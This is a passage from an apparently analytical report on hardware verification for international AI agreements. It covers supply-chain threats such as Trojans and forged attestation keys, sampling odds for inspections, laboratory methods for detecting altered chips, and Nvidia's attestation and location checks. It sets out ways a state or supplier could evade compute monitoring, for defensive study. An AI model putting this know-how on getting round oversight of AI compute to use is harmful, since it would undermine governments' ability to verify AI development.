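The value of *κ* runs from 1 to 5 and reflects how hard the design is to understand in the form the supplier handles, which ranges from readable code to a finished device. The factor *τ* is 1 in a trusted environment and 2 in an untrusted one. The factor *δ* is 2 with direct access to the design and 1 without it. The scores below are for dishonest employees who alter the design or the product.

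| Where the employees work | Environment | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the design | Trusted | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Outside design house | Untrusted | 0.5 to 1 | 4 |
| Foundry | Untrusted | 1.5 to 2 | 4 |
| Packaging and assembly | Untrusted | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment maker | Untrusted | 2.5 | 2 |

The design owner's staff look fairly harmless here only because the study assumes that their workplace is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a company that designs its own chips and wants to know which outsiders to worry about. But under an AI agreement, the designer might answer to the Prover's government. Setting *τ* to 2 for the design owner as well gives its staff an effort of 0.5 to 1 and an impact of 4, the same as the outside design house. A foundry could then do as much damage as a designer, but with more effort, which agrees with NIST's order.

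The agreement is useful but limited, because both sets of scores come from judgement rather than observed attacks. Hensoldt Cyber also lists a foundry alteration that adds no circuits, which is an exception to NIST's reason for placing foundries lower. The two studies disagree about packaging. NIST's Trojan case covers only the stages before packaging, while Hensoldt Cyber rates packaging as a high threat because a dishonest firm could add something inside the package, even though it can no longer change the design.

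### A copied key changes the ranking

Rekhi and colleagues rightly leave provisioning out of the Trojan case, because loading data into a finished chip does not change its circuits. But a Verifier who budgeted by the Trojan ranking alone would spend nothing on provisioning, where one dishonest employee could copy a chip's key and defeat the signed report.

The framework allows for this because its first step is to identify what the attacker wants. NIST's other worked example is the theft of a chip's design. Some designers lock the chip's logic so that it works properly only with a secret key, which keeps the manufacturer from learning the complete design. In that example, the designer and the provisioner don't need to attack anything, because the designer has the unlocked design and the provisioner has the key. Of the remaining parties, the manufacturer is a strong attacker because of its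 experience, but NIST considers a user or recycler with a working chip stronger still. The analyst can therefore ignore provisioning in this example, although it can be one of the most critical stages when the attacker has a different goal.

NIST did not score the forging of an attestation, but an analyst can follow the same steps. The attacker wants a chip to pass as compliant when it breaks the agreement, and the threat is a copied signing key or a false certificate. Collusion makes little difference here, because if a provisioner already has the key, the severity stays at 10 even without the designer, the foundry and the tester. The last two rows of this table extend NIST's method to the proposals for AI chips.

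| Attacker's aim | Strongest parties | What the provisioner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a Trojan | Designer, then integrator, then manufacturer | Nothing, according to NIST |
| Steal a locked design | Designer and provisioner | Hand over the key |
| Forge a signed report | Provisioner and attestation service | Succeed alone |
| Keep chips off the register | Foundry and packager | Notice that the number of keys and chips differs, or hide it |

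Across all the threats, the designer is still the most dangerous party. A company such as Nvidia fills several of the roles that NIST describes as stages, so it could tamper with chips without persuading an outsider to help. Its changes can also be the most expensive to undo, because a fault in the circuits may require new chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

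### Checking the most critical chips most carefully

No government could inspect all 350 factories behind Vera Rubin with equal care. Since no single countermeasure is sufficient, Ilhan and colleagues recommend different levels of assurance for different chips, with the strictest checks on the products and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm.

They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets. Chipmakers are secretive, so outsiders often lack the information to check their work. The aim is a level of trust that governments, including rival ones, can measure.

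The US government has started to use levels of assurance for custom chips. Rambus reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner laboratories published a catalogue of threats to such chips in August 2026, along with recommended practices for the first of three planned levels. Rambus sells licensed circuit designs and has a commercial interest in chip security.

In a Vera Rubin rack, the highest level of scrutiny would have to cover more than the GPUs. Baker and colleagues apply their security concerns to other powerful chips in the same cluster, especially the CPUs. Ordinary quality checks would probably be enough for cables and cooling parts.

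Baker and colleagues point out that a Prover who plans to cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest necessary check. Tiering can therefore weaken the system, because an attacker will prefer a lightly inspected component to the heavily inspected GPU if that component can read a key or alter a report. A component's tier should depend on how much it could undermine the guarantee, which its price and size don't reliably indicate.

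### Ansari's three kinds of attacker

How well a chip is protected also depends on who is attacking it. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property a chip either has or lacks, and sorts attackers into three tiers.

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can deal with much of this, and recent accelerators already have both in some form.
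- **Well-resourced groups other than states** can also attack the hardware physically, if they operate somewhere that tolerates it. Commercial equipment is good enough for some of these attacks, but the groups would have to choose their targets and could not treat chips by the thousand.
- **States** have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and modify it. Because this is too costly to repeat on thousands of chips, Ansari worries more about backdoors inserted during production.

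Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence as the standard. Chips cannot resist every state laboratory, and a treaty may not need them to. Cheating has to cost companies and private groups more than complying, while an attack by a state has to leave signs that somebody will later find through an inspection, a cross-section of the chip or a mismatch in the register. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

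The argument is convincing for attacks by the chip's owner, but it does not address the threat that Ansari himself considers most serious, a backdoor present from the beginning. An inspector could find every seal intact on a chip with such a backdoor.

Inspectors could instead compare the chip with its design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they evaluate the design for backdoors and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, worked out the odds for one such sample. Their proposal adds a guarantee processor, a protected chip that monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. If inspectors examine a share *p* of all devices and *n* devices are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is:

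1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and 1,000 devices are compromised, they have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one compromised device. With 5,000 compromised, the chance is over 99 per cent. A sample is therefore more likely to include an affected chip when a backdoor runs through a whole production run than when only a small batch is altered, which partly answers the objection. But the inspectors must also recognise the alteration, and a larger sample will not help if the designer put the backdoor in the reference files.

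The number of chips an attacker needs also depends on the aim. Aarne and Petrie expect that secretly training a large model would require many compromised devices, while breaking rules on a model's use would require only a few. Stealing a powerful model from the protected system might take just one. Ansari's point about the cost of altering thousands of chips is therefore much more reassuring about secret training than about theft.

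### When additional suppliers help

Spreading production across countries could weaken or strengthen the guarantee, because each additional firm might cheat but might also catch another firm's cheating. A small calculation shows how much the effect depends on how production is arranged. Its figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often chip suppliers are dishonest.

Suppose each supplier has a probability *q* = 2 per cent of being dishonest, independently of the others. If any one of five suppliers can break the guarantee alone, the risk is:

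1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent

If three suppliers must all be dishonest before the guarantee fails, the risk is:

*q*<sup>3</sup> = 0.02<sup>3</sup> = 0.000008, or 8 in a million

The suppliers are equally honest in both examples, yet one risk is about 12,000 times the other. If any one supplier could break the guarantee, increasing their number to ten would raise the risk from 9.6 to about 18 per cent. If the attacker needed every supplier's cooperation, adding a fourth would lower the risk from 8 in a million to 0.16 in a million.

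Most of today's production resembles the case with the 9.6 per cent risk. The licensor of a critical block, the designer, the foundry, the provisioner and the firmware signer could each defeat at least some of the proposed mechanisms alone. Putting these five in different countries does not make any of them check another, and it may make inspection harder, since inspectors would need access under five legal systems. Hensoldt Cyber cites the spread of chip design across companies, countries and continents as one reason Trojans are so hard to catch.

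A few arrangements resemble the case with the much smaller risk. Petrie's licensing scheme could require signatures from several regulators, so one corrupt regulator could not issue a licence alone. In Aarne and Petrie's hardware version of this principle, two rival blocs would each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other contained a matching one. Even if both blocs were dishonest, they and a country outside both could rely on the device as long as the blocs did not cooperate.

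The scheme has drawbacks, including expense. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security hardware rising from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a device, which they think would not make the scheme unworkable. Either bloc could presumably stop the machine by making its processor give a different output. The part that compares the outputs is also a single point of failure, and both sides must trust whatever protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc.

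Independent testing falls between the two cases, and separating it from manufacture is worthwhile only if the tests are good. If the foundry and the tester are separate firms and an honest tester always finds an alteration, both must be dishonest for a Trojan to get through, and the risk is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. If an honest tester finds only half of all alterations, the risk rises to 0.02 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5), or about 1 per cent. That is about half the 2 per cent risk with no tester, but about 25 times the risk with a perfect one.

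Some suppliers are alternatives to one another. Four firms assemble boards and servers for Nvidia, but any one server normally comes from only one of them, so a dishonest assembler could affect only its own share. Having four assemblers makes it more likely that at least one is dishonest, but it limits the damage and gives a Verifier different products to compare. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could also use several suppliers for the computers it uses to check evidence, and run the same calculation on each. If only one supplier had activated a backdoor, the results from its computers would differ from the rest.

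### When one government can direct several firms

The calculation assumed that each supplier's chance of being dishonest is independent of the others'. Governments are the main reason to doubt this, because a single order could reach many companies. State pressure would raise the risk most, proportionally, in the arrangements that looked safest. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a government secretly directs all the suppliers to cooperate, in addition to the risk from each firm. If cheating requires three suppliers to conspire, the risk rises from 8 in a million to slightly over 1 per cent, about 1,250 times as much. If any one of five suppliers could cheat alone, the risk rises only from 9.6 to 10.5 per cent.

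At the extreme, all the suppliers in a country might be honest or dishonest together, again with a 2 per cent chance of dishonesty. Both risks would then be 2 per cent. For the chain of five, that is down from 9.6 per cent, which is the best argument for production in a single country. A Verifier who trusts that country has one government to worry about instead of five unrelated firms. Baker and colleagues mention the US Trusted Foundry Program, a defence scheme, as a possible way for an American Verifier to obtain chips from a designer and foundry it trusts.

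Domestic production does not remove the other risks. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* believes spies could put pressure on people at an onshore foundry too. Another points out that licensed design blocks come with little information about their security, wherever the chip is made.

Several firms in Nvidia's supply chain are under the same government's authority, so they are less independent than they appear. The United States has authority over Nvidia, which fills several roles, and over the design-software vendors Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC, the packager SPIL and the tester KYEC are all Taiwanese. Because KYEC is separate from TSMC, it could catch a dishonest employee or a rogue manager there. But if Taiwan's government directed both companies, KYEC's test results would no longer be a check on TSMC. A government can also influence firms in other countries.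 Ansari gives the example of US export restrictions that extend to the machines of the Dutch firm ASML.

Good evidence shows that governments make demands of technology suppliers, although most of it concerns public measures. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to include location verification before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill could later add features such as anti-tamper protection or reduced performance. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes how US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in 2026. That case concerned access to software, not chips, but it shows how quickly a government order can change what a supplier does for foreign customers.

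A secret instruction would be more dangerous than a public law, because a Verifier can read the law and allow for it. The evidence for secret instructions is weaker. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and use them to argue that each choice needs a justification even in an open design.

However, a chipmaker with foreign customers has a strong commercial reason to resist a secret demand, or at least to worry that somebody will expose it. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with keys that officials could obtain. CSIS recounts that European and Asian companies responded by selling alternatives that promised privacy and sovereignty, while American firms lost business. How much this commercial incentive reassures a Verifier depends on whether the company can refuse, both legally and in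 practice.

### American and Chinese chips

Baker and colleagues single out verification between the United States and China as the case where distrust of chip designers and manufacturers would matter most. Each government would have to judge chips designed by the other's companies, but the two are not in equivalent positions.

| Chips under inspection | Verifier | Suppliers the Prover's government could direct |
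|---|---|---|
| Chinese design and manufacture, used in China | United States | Designer, foundry, packager, provisioner and firmware signer |
| American design, Taiwanese manufacture, used in the United States | China | Designer, firmware signer and any attestation service the designer runs |
| American design, Taiwanese manufacture, used in China | United States | Few or none of the main suppliers |

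An American Verifier could place very little weight on a signed report alone if the chips were designed and manufactured in China. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the designers that have built or announced confidential computing, so the chips may well be able to produce such reports. But every supplier the signature depends on could be subject to the government whose compliance is in question. That government could compromise the design, the manufacture and the keys with a single order, and no outside firm would be in the chain to notice.

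The Verifier would need the design disclosures, flaw testing and chip inspections that Baker and colleagues propose for untrusted designers, and would also need to know how the keys were created. Huawei might refuse to reveal its designs to a rival state, and Nvidia would object for the same reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that losing this secrecy may matter less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips.

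A Chinese Verifier checking American data centres gains only a little from having the chips made outside the United States, because even an honest TSMC would manufacture a dishonest design. TSMC holds the layout files, so it could in principle confirm that Nvidia showed inspectors the same design it sent for manufacture. That would expose a substitution, but not a backdoor already in the files. Beijing might also hesitate to treat a Taiwanese company as neutral, given its dispute with Taiwan and TSMC's dependence on American customers. China would therefore need nearly the same disclosures from Nvidia as the United States would need from Huawei, and it would still have to trust or replace Nvidia's firmware key.

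The American Verifier is in the best position when Chinese data centres use American chips, because American companies designed the chips and sign their firmware. This arrangement is the worst for the Chinese owner, because those companies might be able to track the chips or switch them off, a fear behind China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip. Aarne and Petrie consider a partial exchange, in which each bloc builds the protective enclosures for the other's chips and so has a strong reason to make them hard to defeat. They would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because its designer could hide a flaw in the licensing and use it to restrict the other side's chips.

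This best position may not last. CSIS warns that China uses American controls to justify investment in its own chip industry, and that visible tracking features would strengthen the case for that investment. As Chinese data centres replace American chips with domestic ones, the United States moves from the third row of the table to the first. The brand on a chip is not enough to determine which row applies, because a Chinese product may contain silicon from Taiwan. CSIS also reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

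Some researchers conclude that rival states should not rely on the AI chip for any evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that the Prover and Verifier are hostile states. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) develops a system that operators could add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design, with a network tap on every wire that carries information in or out of the cluster. The taps record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data and have a privacy-preserving facility check it.

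The taps have suppliers too, and Baker and colleagues warn that such devices could hide functions for spying or sabotage. But a tap does far less than a GPU, and the two governments could agree on one simple, open design and both inspect it. Neither would have to give up its preferred AI chips or buy them from the other.

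## Laboratory tests of whether altered chips can be detected

Usage records, location checks and licences, unlike network taps, are reliable only if nobody has altered the AI chip. A Verifier who wants to rely on them needs inspectors who can recognise an altered chip. Researchers have tested in the laboratory whether alterations can be detected, mostly on devices far simpler than an AI accelerator.

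### Comparing chips with their design files

The most direct test is to photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues did this with four chips from 90, 65, 40 and 28nm processes. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips.

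A red team was supposed to plant changes for a blue team to find. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could rebuild a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. For someone who is only looking for mismatches between a chip and its design file, it makes no difference which one was altered. Moos made ten small changes at random positions in each of the four files, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million logic cells, the standard building blocks for simple logical operations. The blue team didn't know what the changes were or where he had made them.

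1. The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip until it reached the layer containing the logic cells. This destroys the chip.
2. A scanning electron microscope took several thousand images, and software joined them into one large picture.
3. The software lined up the picture with the design file. It had to correct a slight distortion, because small errors in joining the images had pulled the picture out of shape.
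4. The software then cut out each cell, compared it with what the file said should be there, and flagged any that did not match.

| | 90nm | 65nm | 40nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Planted changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
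| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Analysis time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28nm chip. Each chip had only ten changes, so the true detection rate at 28nm could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. But an inspector can detect a Trojan by spotting any one of its changed cells. If a Trojan needed three changed cells, and the inspector had an independent 70 per cent chance of spotting each, the chance of spotting at least one would be 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 97 per cent.

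The 517 false alarms are few for 3.4 million cells. On the 28nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, seven of which were real changes. A person could check that many pictures fairly quickly. Puschner and colleagues attribute 161 of the false alarms to dust or debris, and at 28nm a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The team expects better results from a clean room, microscopes built for photographing chips and improved software. It has published its images, design data and code so that others can try.

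An AI accelerator would be much harder to check. Nvidia's older H100 has 80 billion transistors. Advanced chips fit roughly 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the H100's processor covers about 800 square millimetres, more than 800 times the area that the blue team examined on the 28nm chip. At the same rates per square millimetre, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to photograph it, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Both figures are probably too low, because the H100's features are smaller and need sharper images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. A laboratory could divide the work among many microscopes, but checking one chip would still be a large project.

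Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, and they distrust only the factory and the firms that transport the chips. If the layout already contained a backdoor, the finished chip would still match it in every cell, so the comparison can detect tampering by a foundry but not by a designer or an IP licensor.

A match between the chip and the design file would at least show that the designer had not removed a backdoor from the file before giving it to the inspectors. Any backdoor from the designer would then have to be in the file, where expert reviewers might find it.

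Some changes to a chip remain hard to see even with good equipment and an honest file.

### Tests that need no clean reference

Imaging is much less useful when a Verifier has neither a trustworthy layout file nor a chip known to be clean. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), physical inspection commonly needs a trusted image or layout file, and without one, interpreting the results becomes subjective and error-prone. Three groups published work in 2026 on ways to test chips without such a reference.

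*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes LoRD, a program that looks for Trojans in a chip's design instead of in the chip itself. LoRD searches the design's list of gates and connections for structural patterns that Trojans tend to leave, so it needs neither a clean version of the design nor a large collection of labelled examples. On test cases from a 2025 contest at ICCAD, a chip-design conference, it scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 for detecting and locating Trojans in the designs that contained them.

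This work addresses the weakness of the imaging study because it could expose a Trojan that a designer or licensor had inserted. An inspector could follow Ilhan and colleagues' advice to combine countermeasures by first checking the gate list and then comparing the chip with the layout made from it. However, the designer would have to hand over the gate list, one of its most valuable secrets. The average score also leaves out designs without a Trojan, so it gives little idea of how many false alarms to expect. The contest's organisers supplied its Trojans, whereas a government would have time to study any published detector before choosing its own Trojans.

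Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, examine working hardware from outside by measuring the faint electromagnetic signals that circuits give off as they switch. A Trojan changes these signals when it becomes active. The test device was an FPGA, a chip that can be reconfigured to behave like many different circuits. The researchers set it up as an encryption circuit, first without a Trojan and then with four different ones. Two of these leaked the encryption key, and the other two turned the encryption off.

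A probe recorded the signal during each encryption, and in a typical test there were 1,000 of them. A neural network extracted the main features of each recording, and a statistical model sorted the recordings into groups. If they all belong to one group, the circuit has behaved consistently and passes. A second, clearly separate group suggests that something sometimes switches on. The share of abnormal recordings is:

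*β* = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of recordings and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that recording *i* belongs to the largest group. Tahghigh and Salmani call a circuit suspicious if *β* is at least 0.20 and the statistical evidence for more than one group is strong.

| Circuit | *β* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No Trojan | 0 | Passed |
| Key leak, first version | 0.495 | Flagged |
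| Key leak, second version | 0.397 | Flagged |
| Encryption off, first version | 0.212 | Flagged |
| Encryption off, second version | 0.352 | Flagged |

All five results are correct, but one of the Trojans only just crossed the threshold. More importantly, the researchers knew what would activate each Trojan and triggered it often. They expect that in practice a Trojan may show up in only 2 to 5 per cent of recordings, far below the 20 per cent their rule requires. An inspector who did not know the trigger could easily pass an altered chip. The researchers also tested only one clean circuit, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

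*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose test inputs for a buyer who has a processor and its manual but no design files. Processors that run the same instructions tend to share many internal events, including some that rarely occur in normal use and would therefore suit a Trojan's trigger. Hasan and colleagues therefore find the rare events in an open-source processor and have a language model write a test program for each one. If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. The buyer then runs the finished programs on the suspect processor.

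They tried this in simulation on two other open-source processors, treating the designs as secret. For the rarest class of events, the programs triggered 253 of 304 (83 per cent) on the first processor and 86 of 101 (85 per cent) on the second. The rate on the first processor ranged from 79 to 100 per cent depending on the part of the chip. For more complicated triggers, it ranged from about 60 to nearly 100 per cent.

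These are rates of activation, not detection. Once a program has activated a Trojan, another test is needed to detect the effect. Electromagnetic recording might be suitable, since its main weakness is that the Trojan may stay inactive. Hasan and colleagues expect their coverage to fall when a processor has features that the open-source model lacks. Their method also needs a public instruction set and a similar open design, which are easier to find for a small processor than for an Nvidia GPU.

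None of the three groups tested an AI accelerator. Their results justify further research, but a Verifier could not yet use them to declare a rack of GPUs free of altered chips.

### X-ray images of intact chips

Another drawback of electron microscopy for arms control is that it leaves the chips it inspects unusable. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot prove that a leading-edge chip is compliant without destroying it. They know of no non-destructive technique that can image tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. They add that there is no known way to prove two chips identical, so finding dozens of clean chips would not guarantee that the next one is clean. Simpler chips with larger features are easier to check, but slower.

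Published X-ray images seem at first to contradict them. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes how a team led from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland mapped the inside of a chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, without slicing it away layer by layer. The chip, made with a 7nm process, was a commercial AMD processor, as Flaherty reported in *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. The team used ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs a picture from many overlapping X-ray patterns. At 4 nanometres, the picture is sharp enough to show individual transistors.

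But the team imaged only a tiny piece of the processor, and that took 40 hours. It recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second, each in effect a cube with 4-nanometre sides. A slice of the H100 only one micrometre thick would contain:

(800 mm² × 1 μm) / (4 nm)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.25 × 10<sup>16</sup> elements

At 14,000 per second, the scan would take about 28,000 years. Physics Today reports that an upgrade of the Swiss X-ray source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would reduce the time for the whole slice to about 700 years. The real circuits, including their wiring, are several micrometres thick.

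Other instruments image larger areas at lower resolution. *LamNI* describes one at the same institute that imaged part of a 16nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. The image was about 49 micrometres on each side, so it would take some 330,000 like it to cover an H100's processor. The instrument can join images to scan an area up to 12 by 12 millimetres, which is less than a fifth of the processor.

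These instruments depend on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and few inspectors have one. Laboratory equipment has much coarser resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a laboratory system that resolves features of 160 nanometres, and says commercial tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. These resolutions are fine enough to image some of the wiring but far too coarse for modern transistors.

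A brighter laboratory source would help only slowly. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* gives the rule for a thin sample. The number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume, *n*, rises steeply as the resolution *r* becomes finer:

*n* ∝ 1 / *r*<sup>4</sup>

Going from 160 to 4 nanometres makes *r* 40 times smaller, so the scan needs 40<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.6 million, times as many photons.

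In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, the Swiss researchers Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection, and they do not claim to be able to inspect whole chips. They hope to speed the methods up by using the regular way factories lay out circuits, which would also reduce radiation damage to the chip. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* similarly uses the design rules that chips follow as prior knowledge. Inspectors have reason to be careful with these shortcuts, since an image that relies partly on what chips normally look like might be least reliable where a chip is abnormal.

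Harack and colleagues are therefore right that imaging an entire leading-edge chip is difficult, although their wording overstates the difficulty. X-rays can already resolve the smallest parts of a commercial processor, but covering the rest of the chip takes a long time. Inspectors might be able to X-ray one small, important region if they knew where it was.

### Destroying a sample of chips

Since inspectors can't examine a whole chip and put it back to work, they would have to destroy some chips and draw conclusions about the others. Suppose a share *f* of all the chips are altered and inspectors destroy *k* of them at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − *f* of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

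1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of 300 destroyed for testing includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. If only one chip in 100,000 is altered, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. The formula applies when the stock is much larger than the sample. The costs below assume a price of $30,000 per H100, as Baker and colleagues did.

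| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 chips include one | Chips needed for a 95 per cent chance | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 | $9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 | $900 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | $9 billion |

Harack and colleagues point out that a clean sample does not prove that the remaining chips are clean. If all 300 sampled chips pass, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the stock is altered. In a stock of a million chips, that could still be nearly 10,000 altered chips.

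The formula applies only if inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise it with probability *d*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *d* at 70 per cent and 1 per cent of chips altered, inspectors who sample 300 chips have an 88 per cent chance of detecting at least one altered chip, and they would need to sample about 427 to raise that to 95 per cent. They must also choose the chips themselves, and unpredictably, because a Prover who could predict the choice would make sure that the sample contained no altered chips.

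For large chips, laboratory time is a tighter limit than money. At the speed of the German study, one microscope would take about 1,000 years to photograph the whole of 300 H100s. Checking only one square millimetre of each chip, roughly the area examined in the 28nm test, would take about 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, including both imaging and analysis. This is a strong practical argument for the small, separate security block that Baker and colleagues discussed.

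### Whether one altered chip is enough

The smallest share of altered chips that a Verifier must be able to detect depends on what the Prover could do with them. Shavit argues that a large secret training run cannot be done with a few chips. If the run needs *H* calculations in total and lasts *T* days, and each chip can do *a* calculations per day, the Prover needs at least *H* / (*a* × *T*) chips.

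In one of Shavit's examples, a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would occupy at least 314 H100s for a year. If the Prover owns 100,000 chips, that is about 0.3 per cent of them. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within a month of its end. The sampling formula gives the same answer. About 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have saved a snapshot in any given month, so *f* is 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003, and 1 − (1 − 0.003)<sup>771</sup> is about 90 per cent.

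Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the Prover, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Several companies could each contribute a few chips, perhaps on a government's orders, so Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as one stock. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to catch a run of this size. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a larger run takes fewer checks because it involves more chips.

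Most chips can be used again after Shavit's inspections, but finding a Trojan inserted at the factory could require destroying the chip. Even so, replacing 771 H100s a year would cost about $23 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of all 100,000 chips.

Harack and colleagues accept this reasoning for violations that require many altered chips, but object that some violations may require only one. A single altered device that let an outsider into a protected group of chips could expose large amounts of unencrypted data from the whole group.

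Random inspection is almost useless against that threat. When only one chip in the stock is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of chips inspected. Shavit's 771 checks among 100,000 chips would have a 0.8 per cent chance of finding it. To be 95 per cent sure, inspectors would have to inspect, and so destroy, 95 per cent of the chips.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an agreement has to prevent. If it limits the size of training runs, Shavit's argument holds, because a cheating state would have to hide hundreds or thousands of chips from inspectors. But the agreement might also use confidential computing to let one state check another's models without copying them. A single altered chip could then reveal the secrets whose protection persuaded the other state to sign. For that use, Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished chips is not enough, and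 they suggest using chips that both sides help to build.

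## Attestation and location checks on chips now in use

Many data centres contain Nvidia GPUs, which can already attest to their identity, but none yet contains AI chips that rival states have built together. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to use its location checks. The immediate purpose is to enforce US export controls, so the Verifier is the US government and the Prover is a data-centre owner abroad. American regulators have less reason than a Chinese inspector to fear a hidden flaw in an American design, but they have to consider that Nvidia earns money from the customers it is checking.

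### Attestation from Hopper to Vera Rubin

The H100, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, was the company's first GPU with confidential computing. According to Nvidia's documentation, each H100 receives a unique private key during manufacture, stored in fuses on the chip, and Nvidia issues the certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia also signs the firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who interprets Nvidia's documents as showing that the processors already contain the key needed for location checks. The key's presence does not rule out that someone kept a copy when it was installed.

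A customer who wants to check an H100 can send its signed report to Nvidia's attestation service or check the report on their own computer with Nvidia's software. The second option still leaves the customer dependent on Nvidia, because the software relies on the company's list of approved firmware fingerprints and its records of revoked certificates. A Verifier who distrusted Nvidia would still need the independent reference values that Baker and colleagues propose.

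The protected area has grown since then. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, added hardware to encrypt traffic between GPUs, and Vera Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack. Nvidia still signs the firmware and vouches for the keys.

Nvidia does not list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that the H100 can withstand. Confidential computing also does not guarantee that a machine's owner will keep it running. A cloud customer would notice an outage and complain, but a regulator who gets no reply from a chip can't tell whether it is broken, disconnected or in another country.

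Researchers with physical access have defeated comparable protections on commercial processors, and Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to resist such attacks. That is little reassurance for export enforcement, where the smuggler may control the building. Large-scale smuggling would still be harder to hide if every chip had its own key and its own entry in a register, because a smuggler would need a thousand keys to keep a thousand missing chips responding to checks.

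### Fleet Intelligence

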